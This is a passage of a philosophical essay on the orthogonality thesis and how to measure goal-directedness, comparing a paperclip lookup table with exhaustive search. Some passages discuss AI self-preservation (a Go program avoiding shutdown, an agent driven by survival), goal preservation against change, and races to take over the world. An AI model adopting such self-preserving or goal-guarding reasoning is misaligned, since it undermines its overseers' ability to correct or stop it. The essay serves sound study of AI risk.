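Armstrong's informal criterion for having a goal is stricter than optimality, because it requires an agent to reach similar outcomes from very different starting positions. The paperclip table does fairly well by this standard, since it ends with a net gain of 0, 8 or 16 paperclips, depending on the wire.

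But if an electrician accidentally crosses two connections in the sensor, it shows "good" for bad wire and "bad" for good wire. The table still upgrades in the first round. After that it runs on bad wire and upgrades on good wire, which is the optimal policy for minimizing the final number of paperclips. The expected result is now a loss of 10 paperclips instead of a gain of 10, although no row of the table has changed. So Armstrong's criterion can assign a goal only to the table together with its sensor and factory.

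If a faulty sensor leads a human operator to ruin paperclips, we would still say the operator was trying to make them, because the operator believed the wire was good. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes this approach to AI agents, judging their behaviour against their internal beliefs as well as the facts. The approach doesn't help with the table, which records sensor readings but has nothing connecting the reading "good" with more paperclips rather than fewer. It therefore has no mistaken belief that could explain the ruined paperclips.

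### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

Dennett held that we can treat a system as having beliefs and goals if this helps us predict what it will do, an approach he called the intentional stance. It does not help with the 14-row table, since reading the right row is quicker than working out how to make paperclips. It is more useful for a chess tablebase with trillions of positions. Nobody could memorise the entries, but we can still predict that a program using them will win from a winning position.

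*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* applies a similar idea to Shah's argument. It accepts that every behaviour maximises some utility function, but argues that a system will seem goal-directed to us when it is useful to model it as a maximiser. Modelling a twitching robot as maximising a utility function that rewards twitching is not useful, because we have to know that the robot twitches before we can write the function down.

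Predictions of this kind can fail in unusual cases. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot whose program finds anything that looks blue and shoots it with a laser. An observer might say that its goal is to reduce the amount of blue in the world, and then have to add an exception for holograms. The essay compares adding such exceptions to overfitting a curve, and concludes that the robot "is not maximizing or minimizing anything". Dennett's view still allows the goal to be a good description of the robot, as long as it predicts well without many exceptions.

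*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure of how strongly a policy pursues a given goal.

1. Choose the decisions to study and the outcomes that the goal could be about.
2. For every level of success at the goal, work out how an agent would behave if it reached that level but was otherwise as random as possible.
3. Find the level that best predicts the actual policy, and measure how much better it predicts than random guessing does.

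In their example, a mouse has cheese to its left or its right. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19 for the goal of getting cheese. If it always goes towards it, it scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2 and the highest possible score for a choice between two options.

This measure deals with both trivial utility functions. A constant function gives no reason to expect one action over another, so every policy scores 0 for it. The function that rewards a table for following its own rows is harder to exclude. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the goal can be about the policy's own actions. They therefore allow only goals about other things, such as where the mouse ends up.

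We can apply this to the paperclip machine by allowing only goals about the final number of paperclips. The 14-row table is the only optimal table for making the most paperclips, so it gets the maximum score for three choices, about 2.08. Another possible table upgrades first, runs on good wire in the second round, and in the third round runs only if the wire was good in the first round. By then the first wire no longer has any effect, so we can't predict the third move better than a coin toss from any goal about the final number of paperclips. This table therefore can't score more than 1.39. The measure uses behaviour alone to distinguish a policy that serves an outcome from one that doesn't.

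The table for ruining as many paperclips as possible also scores 2.08 for the goal of making them, because we can predict its moves perfectly by assuming it pursues the opposite of that goal. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest giving a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance at the goal.

They also tested the measure on a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent had to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. When they widened the goal from one square to four, the optimal policy's score for that goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9. Many policies do well at an easy goal, so success at it is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. But when they scored the policy against whichever goal fitted it best, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal that included only those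 squares predicted its behaviour better. This counts directly against premise 3, because the goal that a policy is optimal for may not be the one that best explains it.

### Final goals and observers' choices

The orthogonality thesis is about final goals, which measures based on prediction are bad at distinguishing from instrumental ones. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can influence one thing only through another, it scores at least as high for the second as for the first. Suppose a buyer pays a fixed price for each paperclip, and the machine can affect its owner's bank balance only through these sales. The machine will then seem to pursue paperclips at least as strongly as money, whichever is its final goal. MacDermott and colleagues see this as an advantage, because we can look for signs of a long-term goal without waiting for the long term.

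The score also depends on which outcomes the observer lists. A policy can score low because the list omits the outcome it aims at, so MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as evidence, and a low score doesn't show that a goal is absent. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They examine methods based on behaviour and methods that look for goals inside a model, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The paperclip example supports a weaker conclusion. Once the list is fixed, the table's score is a matter of fact, but nothing about the table determines which list to use.

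Later research has tried to separate goals from ability. According to the 2026 evaluation of language model agents, Everitt and colleagues devised a measure in 2025 that accounts for an AI's abilities, and found that it differed from plain performance. The evaluation also cites a 2025 proof that behaviour gives only limited information about an agent's goal when the agent's model of the world is wrong or its circumstances change.

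A more optimistic result, from Amin and Singh in 2016, is that an observer who can design new environments and watch an agent act in them can in principle identify its goal. This requires strong assumptions, including that the agent acts optimally and adapts perfectly to each new environment. A lookup table for one game can't meet the second assumption.

### If actions had different effects

Shah's earlier post, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, compares two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One searches through the possible moves using the rules, and the other looks up its moves in a table. If the rules are reversed, so that three in a row loses, the search program still plays perfectly, but the table loses to almost anyone. Shah suggests that an agent is goal-directed if we can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by asking what would best achieve the goal.

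The comparison is a little unfair because the search program reads the new rules before it plays, and the table has no way to receive them. If someone added a switch between rows for the normal game and rows for the reversed one, the table would pass, but it would fail on the next change that nobody had prepared for. So Shah's test shows how narrow a table is, and a table that covered every possible set of rules would pass it.

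*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar idea precise by defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The paper contrasts a firm that sets its price to maximise profit with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The firm would probably charge something else if it found out that customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water only by accident, since it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

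In their main example, a mouse stands between two squares on slippery ice and usually finds cheese on the right. The experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, gives the mouse a chance to learn this, and checks whether it now goes left. If it does, where it ends up matters to its choice.

A further experiment can separate final goals from instrumental ones. Suppose we want to know whether a factory owner values paperclips themselves or only the money they bring in. We stop the payments, tell the owner, and then change how many paperclips each run makes. An owner who wanted paperclips has a reason to adjust the schedule, but one who only wanted money does not. A measure based only on observed behaviour leaves out this experiment. We learn nothing about the 14-row table from the experiment, because the table never adjusts its schedule.

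Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a thermostat. If someone converted the heater into a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in cold rooms, so it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. They say the same of an AI policy that stops changing after training, and suggest that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

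The paperclip table fits this pattern. If good wire became rarer, the program that fills in the table by backward induction would produce different rows, so the program and the table together pass. A commenter under Shah's earlier post similarly suggests that creating or specifying the noughts-and-crosses table involves goal-directed behaviour. Shah agrees that some goal picks out the table from all the others but says this goal need not be inside the machine. An identical table made by coin tosses has no such process behind it, so on this view it is like the rock.

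Larger tables are harder to classify. Suppose the machine plays the paperclip game a thousand times in a row, counts its stock after each round, and has a row for every possible sequence of observations. Suppose also that whoever filled in the rows allowed for a crossed sensor. After a few ruined batches, the machine would reach rows where the action for a "bad" reading is to run. It would then be playing differently because its actions had different effects. Kenton and colleagues describe their mouse as adapting over repeated games in the same way, so this table seems to count as an agent, even though its entries never change. The definition excludes tables that cover one situation, but not tables in general.

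MacDermott and colleagues object that the test also depends on how one draws the causal model. Kenton and colleagues' method needs separate variables for the rules that govern each part of the system. The same mouse counts as an agent in a diagram that has these variables but not in one that leaves them out.

### Behaviour or structure

The AI safety researcher Adam Shimi argues that whether a system has a goal should depend only on its behaviour. We ask whether an AI has goals to predict things such as whether it will be safe, and these depend on what it does. If two systems that always behaved alike could differ in goal-directedness, the concept would be no use for such predictions. Shimi's later restatement, *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, adds that even a definition based on a system's structure has to limit how the system behaves.

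In Shimi's view, a table that matched a planner in every possible circumstance would have the same goal as the planner. The 14-row table matches the exhaustive search program only as long as the rules stay the same, so Shimi can agree with Shah that the two differ.

Critics reply that the only systems with identical behaviour and very different workings are impossibly large tables, and that we shouldn't fit an everyday concept to such cases. They add that knowing how a system works helps to predict what it will do next. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo looks ahead through many possible games of Go, but one of its neural networks can also play well without looking ahead. It would be difficult to tell the two apart by watching them, yet knowing which one is playing helps to predict its moves in positions that nobody has seen it play. Shimi can accept this, because the point treats structure as evidence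 about behaviour.

As with Copeland's reply to Block, defenders of the existence argument can't set impossible tables aside, because their own argument relies on them.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* distinguishes behavioural from mechanistic goal-directedness. A system is behaviourally goal-directed if goals predict what it does, and mechanistically goal-directed if we can divide it into a goal and a process that pursues the goal. The post compares this to two kinds of simple computing machine, one that always has a single next step and one that can have several. A machine of the first kind can imitate one of the second, so it can belong to the second kind by its behaviour and the first by its mechanism.

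The paperclip table imitates a planner whose goal is to make paperclips, but its mechanism is only a list. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests that could show this by intervening in a system to check whether it stores a goal or only appears to have one. Exhaustive search stores its goal in the scoring rule, where an experimenter could intervene, but the table has no part that stores a goal.

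Some machines fall between the two. Each row of a table could store the value of running and the value of upgrading instead of an instruction, and the machine could pick the higher. Most chess tablebases work roughly like this. Such a machine ranks its options by how well they serve a goal. But each stored value combines the goal with the probabilities of what will happen next, so changing the goal would require recalculating the values.

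It can also be unclear which part of a machine has the goal. Armstrong suggests building an AI with almost any measurable goal by joining a simple supervisor to a clever agent that cares above all about surviving. The supervisor measures progress toward the goal and punishes or erases the agent if there is too little. If the supervisor counts paperclips, the whole machine makes paperclips from almost any starting point and contains a part that represents the goal, so paperclips are its final goal in the mechanistic sense. But the agent, which supplies the machine's intelligence, makes paperclips only to survive.

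### The table and exhaustive search

The difference between the table and exhaustive search is clearest when the goal has consequences that don't show up in the original game. For example, one search program might count a ruined paperclip as one lost, while another counts it as a hundred lost. Both programs make the same moves in the original game, so the tables that record those moves are identical.

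Now suppose the sensor starts giving one wrong reading in ten, and we give both programs this error rate. In the last round, with no upgrades, the sensor shows "good". On average, running makes 3.6 paperclips and ruins 0.4. The first program scores this at 3.2 and runs, while the second scores it at −36.4 and upgrades. Each program's scoring rule already determined what it would do in this case. Nothing in the table determines what the table would do, so there is no right answer about which of the two goals it had.

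If the table also covered unreliable sensors, its rows would differ between the two goals. The more situations a table covers, the fewer goals fit it, which is also why Amin and Singh's observer needs to design new environments. A table that covered every situation would leave very little doubt about which outcomes its policy favoured, but no part of it would represent those outcomes.

| What having a goal requires | 14-row table | Exhaustive search |
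|---|---|---|
| An optimal policy for the goal (premise 3) | yes, for countless goals | yes, for the same countless goals |
| Similar outcomes from different starting points (Armstrong) | only within the game | in any game whose rules it has |
| Behaviour that the goal predicts well (MacDermott and colleagues) | yes, maximum score | yes, maximum score |
| Adapting if actions had different effects (Kenton and colleagues) | no, unless we include whatever filled it in | yes, if it receives the new rules |
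| A separate part that represents the goal (the mechanistic sense) | no | yes |

Even a search program can fail Kenton and colleagues' test. A program with the rules of one game fixed in its code would keep calculating with them after they had changed, and would fail in the same way as the thermostat. To pass, it would need a way to learn the new rules. A machine can therefore have an explicit goal without being able to adapt, and vice versa.

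## What each view of intelligence does to the existence argument

Exhaustive search more plausibly has a goal than the lookup table does, but premise 2 of the existence argument also requires the machine to be highly intelligent. Whether it is depends on what "intelligent" means, and the word must mean the same thing in premise 2 and the conclusion. If a defender defines intelligence as performance to get premise 2 accepted, the argument does not show that a thinker with an odd goal is possible, even though some readers may take "a highly intelligent agent" in the conclusion to mean something that thinks.

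Critics can make the same mistake by treating Block's claim that the lookup table doesn't think as a judgment of its ability. Leela's chess network has a rating above 2,600, and measuring that didn't require settling whether it thinks. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, by the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), quotes a passage in which Bostrom takes intelligence to be roughly "the capacity for instrumental reasoning" and says that intelligent search for the best plans can serve any goal. Exhaustive search fits this description much better than the table does.

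### If performance is enough

On a definition like Legg and Hutter's, the argument succeeds. A machine that follows the optimal policy for a demanding goal across many kinds of environment scores as well as anything could, however it picks its actions, so premise 2 holds. A defender can satisfy premise 3 by choosing exhaustive search, which encodes its goal in a scoring rule. So for nearly any goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal is logically possible.

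The existence argument refutes the claim that every possible mind must end up with certain values. Yudkowsky points out that we can write formulas for agents that are larger than their environments and pursue whatever goal we put in. Armstrong cites A. Kornai as someone who holds the view Yudkowsky is attacking. Kornai starts from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. A search program that scores futures by counting paperclips respects nobody's rights, so anyone who accepts the program as an agent has to give up Gewirth's principle.

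The simplest of these formulas describe agents that cannot modify themselves, which leaves open whether an agent that could examine and rewrite itself would be driven towards particular goals. Yudkowsky answers that researchers have already described self-examining agents that keep whatever goal they start with. As of early 2017, the computing time these agents needed grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they reasoned about. A quantity that grows like 2^(2^n) is about 10^308 when n is 10, so these agents too are only logically possible.

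Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, asked who denies that such agents are logically possible. He asked this in a discussion of a short post by Armstrong (2012), *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence*, which argues that if every superintelligence must converge on one true morality, its creators cannot prevent this and so cannot control it. Yudkowsky commented that on this view it must be "mysteriously impossible" to build a system that generates possible actions, predicts their consequences and selects among them by any criterion except the true one.

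Wei Dai agreed that this sounds implausible, but suggested that it would hardly matter if the only practical way to build a superintelligence severely limited its goals. People might have to evolve one, for example, or copy the smartest humans into computers and let the copies modify themselves, while every attempt at a general planning tool failed to compete with humans. The orthogonality thesis would still be true as a claim about logical possibility, but it would have little bearing on the machines that anyone could build. Wei Dai doubted that any AI researcher thinks a builder with unlimited intelligence and computing power would be restricted to a few goals. Kornai's view shows that the weak claim does have opponents, but most of the dispute about AI is with other people.

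### If the process must be rich enough

If intelligence requires more than looking up prepared answers, the table is not intelligent and the argument has to rely on a machine that plans. Yudkowsky's three steps of generating, predicting and selecting describe exhaustive search, and a designer can replace its selection criterion. Someone who accepts search as a rich enough process therefore has no reason to resist the argument. Block's paper does not settle whether search is rich enough, because he never says how much richness intelligence requires.

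If search is too simple to count as intelligence, the defender needs a machine that thinks more as people do and could still have any goal. Armstrong starts with people themselves. Among famous scientists, he counts Darwin as very humanitarian, Newton as vindictive and Wernher von Braun as amoral, and he lists human motivations that range from those of saints to those of serial killers. These examples are good evidence that human-like thinking can serve many different goals, but they cover only goals that some human has had. He then imagines taking a mind like that of a charity worker obsessed with saving distant lives and replacing "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips in the universe". He admits that this is more speculative. Nobody knows whether a human mind contains a goal component that could be replaced without damaging the rest.

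Armstrong also proposes joining two machines. One is an oracle, a superintelligent AI that only answers questions about the world, such as what would follow from a decision. The other is a human-level AI with the desired goal, which asks the oracle about each of its options and takes the one that serves the goal best. This works however rich the oracle's thinking is, because its answers about consequences don't depend on what the questioner wants. Armstrong says that anyone who rejects this has to hold that nobody can build an oracle.

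Wei Dai's scenario supposes exactly that, at least until the builders are superintelligent themselves. It is also unclear which machine the argument is about. The smaller AI has the goal and the oracle has the superior intelligence, so a critic can say that no single mind has both. The same complaint applies to Armstrong's supervisor that punishes a clever agent for making too few paperclips. Armstrong replies that a humanlike agent would quickly take on the supervisor's goals, as hostages sometimes do with their captors. That reply might work for goals that humans can come to care about, but it is weaker evidence for a goal like counting paperclips.

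*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. If a rich process has to develop its values and knowledge together, no such mind will have a replaceable goal. The orthogonality thesis could still be true, because it requires only that some intelligent agent be possible for each goal, and each agent could be built quite differently. But a defender could no longer prove the thesis for all goals at once by pointing to a replaceable part. They would need some other reason to think that a rich mind is possible for each goal.

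### If economy counts

If an intelligent machine has to be economical with both memory and computation, neither the table nor exhaustive search qualifies in a complicated world.

Readers of Yudkowsky's Arbital page could record how probable they thought a claim was, and some, including Yudkowsky, had put the orthogonality thesis at 99%. In the discussion under the page, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2015) asked whether the thesis covered "an arbitrarily dumb search given arbitrarily large amounts of computing power" or also required high efficiency. He preferred the second reading because it is the one that matters for forecasting, and he thought 99% was "clearly crazy" on that reading. He added that if "can exist" means physically possible, only the second reading works, because any physical system probably has limited resources.

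Yudkowsky replied that he would count the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could think 95% as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources, and have about as advanced technology. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, on which the efficiency gap shrinks towards zero as systems become more sophisticated. He thought 99% confidence was too high even if the thesis required only 50% efficiency, though he would then have called it at least very likely. The only robust argument he saw was that agents without resource limits can probably have any goal. He wrote that this doesn't address efficiency, and he found even this claim "a bit dicey".

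In a later reply under Yudkowsky's page, Christiano sketched three ways in which the efficient version might fail.

- Systems that simply want to reproduce and expand their own influence might have an advantage. Any other powerful system might have to spend effort preventing its internal processes from spreading themselves instead of serving its goal.
- Useful algorithms might work by optimising their own sensory signals. Directing them at anything in the outside world could then use up a constant share of the system's resources.
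- General-purpose reasoning might not work on a large scale unless the goal shapes it throughout. More complicated goals would then take at least a little more work to pursue.

Giving the system a short goal that refers to a long one, such as "do whatever is written in the envelope over there", might avoid the third problem. Christiano answered that even the reference could take more space than the simplest possible goal, so some loss could remain. He thought the thesis was much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips, so most plausible failures would be bad news.

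Christiano didn't think a small loss of efficiency would matter much in practice. If two projects race to take over the world, and each project's productivity varies at random by about a factor of two, a project with a 5% handicap would still have about a 48% chance of being ahead. He called such a loss "regrettable but certainly not catastrophic". An agent with an awkward goal could thus be physically possible and powerful but slightly worse than its rivals, so someone who cares about efficiency should ask how much each goal reduces it, as well as whether the goal is possible. Lookup tables and exhaustive search give no information about that reduction, because they need impractical amounts of memory or computation whatever the goal.

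The mathematician Anton Geraschenko (2016) complained in a comment on the same page as Christiano's that people defend the thesis in a "true-but-useless" form and then apply it in a useful but implausible one, perhaps without noticing the switch. He gave the example of an agent with circular preferences, such as the person who keeps paying to swap one fruit for another until they get the original apple back. The existence argument doesn't cover such an agent, because no utility function represents its preferences. Each fruit would need a higher number than the one before it, which is impossible in a circle.

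Yudkowsky replied that nothing he bases on the thesis requires circular preferences, since an agent that makes paperclips and a friendly one should both still exist without them. Geraschenko worried more about restrictions that nobody has discovered yet. He pointed out that there are infinitely many integers, yet none has two different prime factorisations. Likewise, we can't infer from the number of possible minds that there is one for every goal. He thought there might well be theorems showing that great cognitive power restricts goals. In his view, the formulas for unbounded agents prove the thesis only for a wider range of minds than the one we care about.

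This criticism is fair against anyone who proves the thesis with a giant table and then applies it to machines that people might build. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* finds a similar ambiguity in Armstrong's paper, which begins with a claim about which agents can exist. But Armstrong and Yudkowsky also offer arguments meant to cover agents with limited resources, and these need to be tested separately.

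### Armstrong's impossible designer

Armstrong imagines an agent like AIXI, with its impractical resources, given the task of designing an AI that could exist in our world and would accomplish the designer's goal. With its vast intelligence, it would design the most effective limited agent for that goal. Armstrong says it doesn't matter that the designer could never exist. If its design obeys the laws of physics, an agent built to that design is physically possible, whether or not anyone could find the design.

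That step is valid, and it doesn't even need the designer. Any physical computer can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them does best for a given goal and environment. The same reasoning proves premise 1. But the best program may still do poorly. Yudkowsky gives the example of trying to make a certain scrambled code, computed from the quantum state of the whole universe, come out as zero as often as possible. He thinks nobody could work out how to do this even if paid, and the most effective machine might do no better than one that did nothing. The argument therefore also has to assume that limited machines can pursue the goal well, which is very plausible for making paperclips.

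A more serious problem is that the program that best achieves a goal need not have that goal as its final goal. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström 2021) gives an example in which a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximiser and reads its source code. If the captive rewrites its goal to preserving ecosystems, the captor will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. The captive rewrites its goal because that leads to more paperclips.

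A designer who wanted paperclips and foresaw this meeting would build an agent that cared about ecosystems from the start. So in a world with such a captor, the most effective machine for making paperclips does not have paperclips as its goal.

Armstrong could instead tell the designer to produce an efficient agent that has the goal itself. He describes a version of this for humans, in which a truthful and powerful being promises a society great rewards if it designs an algorithm with a certain goal and threatens to destroy the society if it fails. The being also promises that nobody will ever use the algorithm, which removes any moral objection to designing it. But the argument then depends on whether an efficient algorithm with that final goal is possible, because even a brilliant designer cannot produce one if it isn't.

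So the thought experiment mostly makes the thesis look hard to deny. Armstrong lists seven things that someone who rejects the thesis for some goal must believe. They include the claims that a society would fail to design an efficient algorithm with that goal even with huge resources and a million years, and that no training by rewards and no evolutionary pressure could ever produce one. These do follow if no such algorithm is possible. But he also includes the claim that a wealthy and highly motivated society could not achieve the goal itself, and says this runs against everything we know about human nature. A critic need not accept that claim, because people might make paperclips superbly for pay or under threat even if no efficient agent could want paperclips for their own sake.

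### Yudkowsky's argument from pay

Yudkowsky's aliens who pay a fortune for each paperclip are supposed to close that gap. To earn the money, people would have to work out how many paperclips a given policy would produce and how to find a policy that produces many. Neither problem is especially hard. An agent whose final goal is paperclips has to solve the same two problems, so according to the strong form of the thesis it can do at least as well as the people working for pay.

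Unlike the argument from lookup tables, this one applies to limited agents, since real people could do the work. It also rules out some apparent objections, for example that some goals take more work than others. In the three-round paperclip game, a planner that wants to finish exactly 12 paperclips up has to distinguish 24 situations, twice as many as one that wants the most paperclips. But a planner hired to reach the first goal would have the same extra work, so the difference comes from the goal and does not count against the thesis.

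Geraschenko objected that the argument seems to compare how hard goals are to accomplish, not how hard they are to hold. A comparison with beliefs shows why this matters. Aliens could pay you to act as if 2 + 2 = 5 whenever they were watching, and you could do it well because you would still do your other sums correctly. That doesn't show that a machine that really believed 2 + 2 = 5 could reason as well as you. In general, the fact that someone can act a certain way for pay doesn't show that a mind could be that way without reasoning worse.

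Yudkowsky considers whether his arguments would also prove that capable minds could believe 2 + 2 = 5. He thinks the argument from the sheer number of possible minds comes close to proving this, but that goals differ importantly from beliefs. A false belief about arithmetic leads to wrong predictions, whereas a preference for paperclips need not, because "how many paperclips would result?" is a factual question that a machine can answer without any view about whether paperclips are worth having. This is clearly correct for exhaustive search. The part that predicts what will happen never uses the scoring rule, so changing the rule cannot make the predictions worse.

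It is less clear that the existence argument works for an agent that has to decide what to think about. Hired humans bring curiosity, pride in their work and friendships to the job, and may do better research because of them. Yudkowsky replies that a paperclip maximiser doesn't need curiosity for its own sake. If you can see that studying electromagnetism will lead to more paperclips, a sufficiently capable maximiser can see it too, and will study electromagnetism. He says this holds for at least some agent designs.

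The reply works if the agent can estimate the value of an inquiry at least as well as an observer could. Curiosity is useful partly because people follow it when they can't make that estimate. A limited agent might imitate it with a rule such as "spend a tenth of your time on whatever surprises you", adopted because such rules have produced more paperclips in the past. Nothing suggests that relying on such rules would be a large handicap, but whether it would reduce efficiency at all is an empirical question of the kind Christiano raised. The argument from pay therefore makes it likely that very capable agents with strange final goals are physically possible, but gives much weaker support to the claim that they lose no efficiency.

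### If intelligence includes judging ends well

Some philosophers have defended richer notions of intelligence or rationality, on which an intelligent being must also have reasonable aims. Neither the lookup table nor exhaustive search meets this standard, even if its goal happens to be excellent, because backward induction takes the utility function as given without evaluating it. On this definition, a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is a contradiction in terms, and the orthogonality thesis is false for all bad goals.

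*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) avoids the conflict by distinguishing intelligence, which means optimising within a given goal, from wisdom, which means questioning whether that goal is worth pursuing. The paper accepts that the orthogonality thesis would be false if intelligence implied wisdom. It also acknowledges that the boundary between them isn't sharp and that wisdom is currently harder to measure.

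Müller and Cannon argue that people who warn of AI catastrophe rely on two notions of intelligence without saying so. They reconstruct the standard argument from two premises, the orthogonality thesis and a "singularity claim" that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Müller and Cannon accept each premise on its own, but think the singularity claim is about general intelligence, the kind humans have, while the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. If so, the argument is invalid.

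Müller and Cannon can accept everything that the lookup table and exhaustive search show, since both are about instrumental ability. Their objection applies to machines general enough to be dangerous. A chess program knows nothing about the world outside the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to step outside the game and realise that it needs electricity, or that it could weaken its opponents. Müller and Cannon compare the chess program to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and a machine that can step outside the game to a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

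Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who believe in the danger suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They see no reason why a more general intelligence could not reflect on its goals, revise them and act on the result, as humans do.

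Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both claims. He says the program can consider the second thought but will judge it false, because the program can only understand "more important" in terms of games won. He compares the thought to the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, which a more intelligent agent is less likely to accept. He thinks a superintelligent AI might sometimes reflect on its final goal but would rarely change it, since it would use its current goal to decide whether to change it.

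Suppose that before the first round of the paperclip game, the exhaustive search program can rewrite its own scoring rule so that it tries to finish with as few paperclips as possible. It predicts that it would lose 10 paperclips on average with the new rule and gain 10 with the current one, so it keeps the current one. If someone promised to add 25 paperclips to the stock in return for the change, it would predict an average gain of 15 and accept, like Häggström's captive. A thought moves this program only if it changes the expected number of paperclips, so the line between the thoughts that move it and those that don't is not arbitrary.

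Müller and Cannon could answer that this is not what they mean by reflecting on goals, because the program evaluates a new goal only by what it would do for the old one. Under *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, Cannon's post inviting comments on the paper, one reader offered AIXI-tl as an obvious counterexample, a superintelligent system whose goal stays fixed. Another replied that AIXI is "not an example of a system that can reason about goals". AIXI therefore refutes Müller and Cannon only if it has the right kind of intelligence, just as Block's machine refutes behaviourism only if his readers agree that it has no intelligence. A third commenter noted that agents can consider any proposition without being moved by it.

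Müller and Cannon discuss the possibility of moral insight without motivation and think it would need substantial argument. Häggström treats the opposite view as needing just as much, because intelligence would make a machine good only if three contested doctrines were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and anyone who knows them must act on them. He calls this combination a tall order. But he concedes that his own case is slightly circular, because it assumes that an agent can keep making paperclips as a stable final goal, which would be impossible if the three doctrines were true.

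The claim that intelligence includes good judgement about ends could be a definition or a factual claim about minds. If it is a definition, the orthogonality thesis fails only because of how the word "intelligence" is used, and we can restate the thesis with another word, such as Armstrong's "efficiency". If it is a factual claim, Müller and Cannon would have to show that efficient planning brings moral motivation with it. Exhaustive search is a counterexample unless they mean only planners with limited resources.

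### Whether the label matters for danger

For people worried about AI, much of this may look like a dispute about the word "intelligence". Yudkowsky holds that no definition can make a paperclip maximiser less powerful, and he imagines one that builds Dyson spheres, structures that capture a star's energy. Armstrong remarks that we don't expect a cruise missile's trigger to block detonation because people will die, and asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different. Müller and Cannon themselves conclude that highly capable instrumental AI could cause significant damage if people designed or used it badly, though they would not call it superintelligence.

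This is a good reply to a definition that excludes machines because their aims are bad, and to Block if the machine can be built. An endgame tablebase can beat you whether or not it thinks. But the reply doesn't help the existence argument's examples. The lookup table is too large to exist, so it can't harm anyone. Exhaustive search can exist, but it can't look far enough ahead in a complicated world to be dangerous.

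Efficient use of resources is therefore the one condition that matters both for danger and for the meaning of "intelligence". Real machines do harm by being competent with the memory and computation they have. A critic who rejects the lookup table because it wastes resources has identified why it would never threaten anybody, and a defender can't answer that by saying labels don't matter. To argue about danger, the defender has to rely on Armstrong's and Yudkowsky's arguments about limited agents, or on evidence from machines that people have built.

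| What intelligence requires | Lookup table | Exhaustive search | What remains of the existence argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance in many environments | highly intelligent if it covers them | highly intelligent if it has their rules | all of it, for logical possibility |
| A rich enough process | not intelligent | disputed | the version based on search or on a richer planner with a replaceable goal |
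| Economy of memory and computation | not intelligent | not intelligent in a complicated world | nothing without a separate argument about limited agents |
| Good judgement about ends | not intelligent | not intelligent | nothing, unless we restate the thesis in terms of ability |
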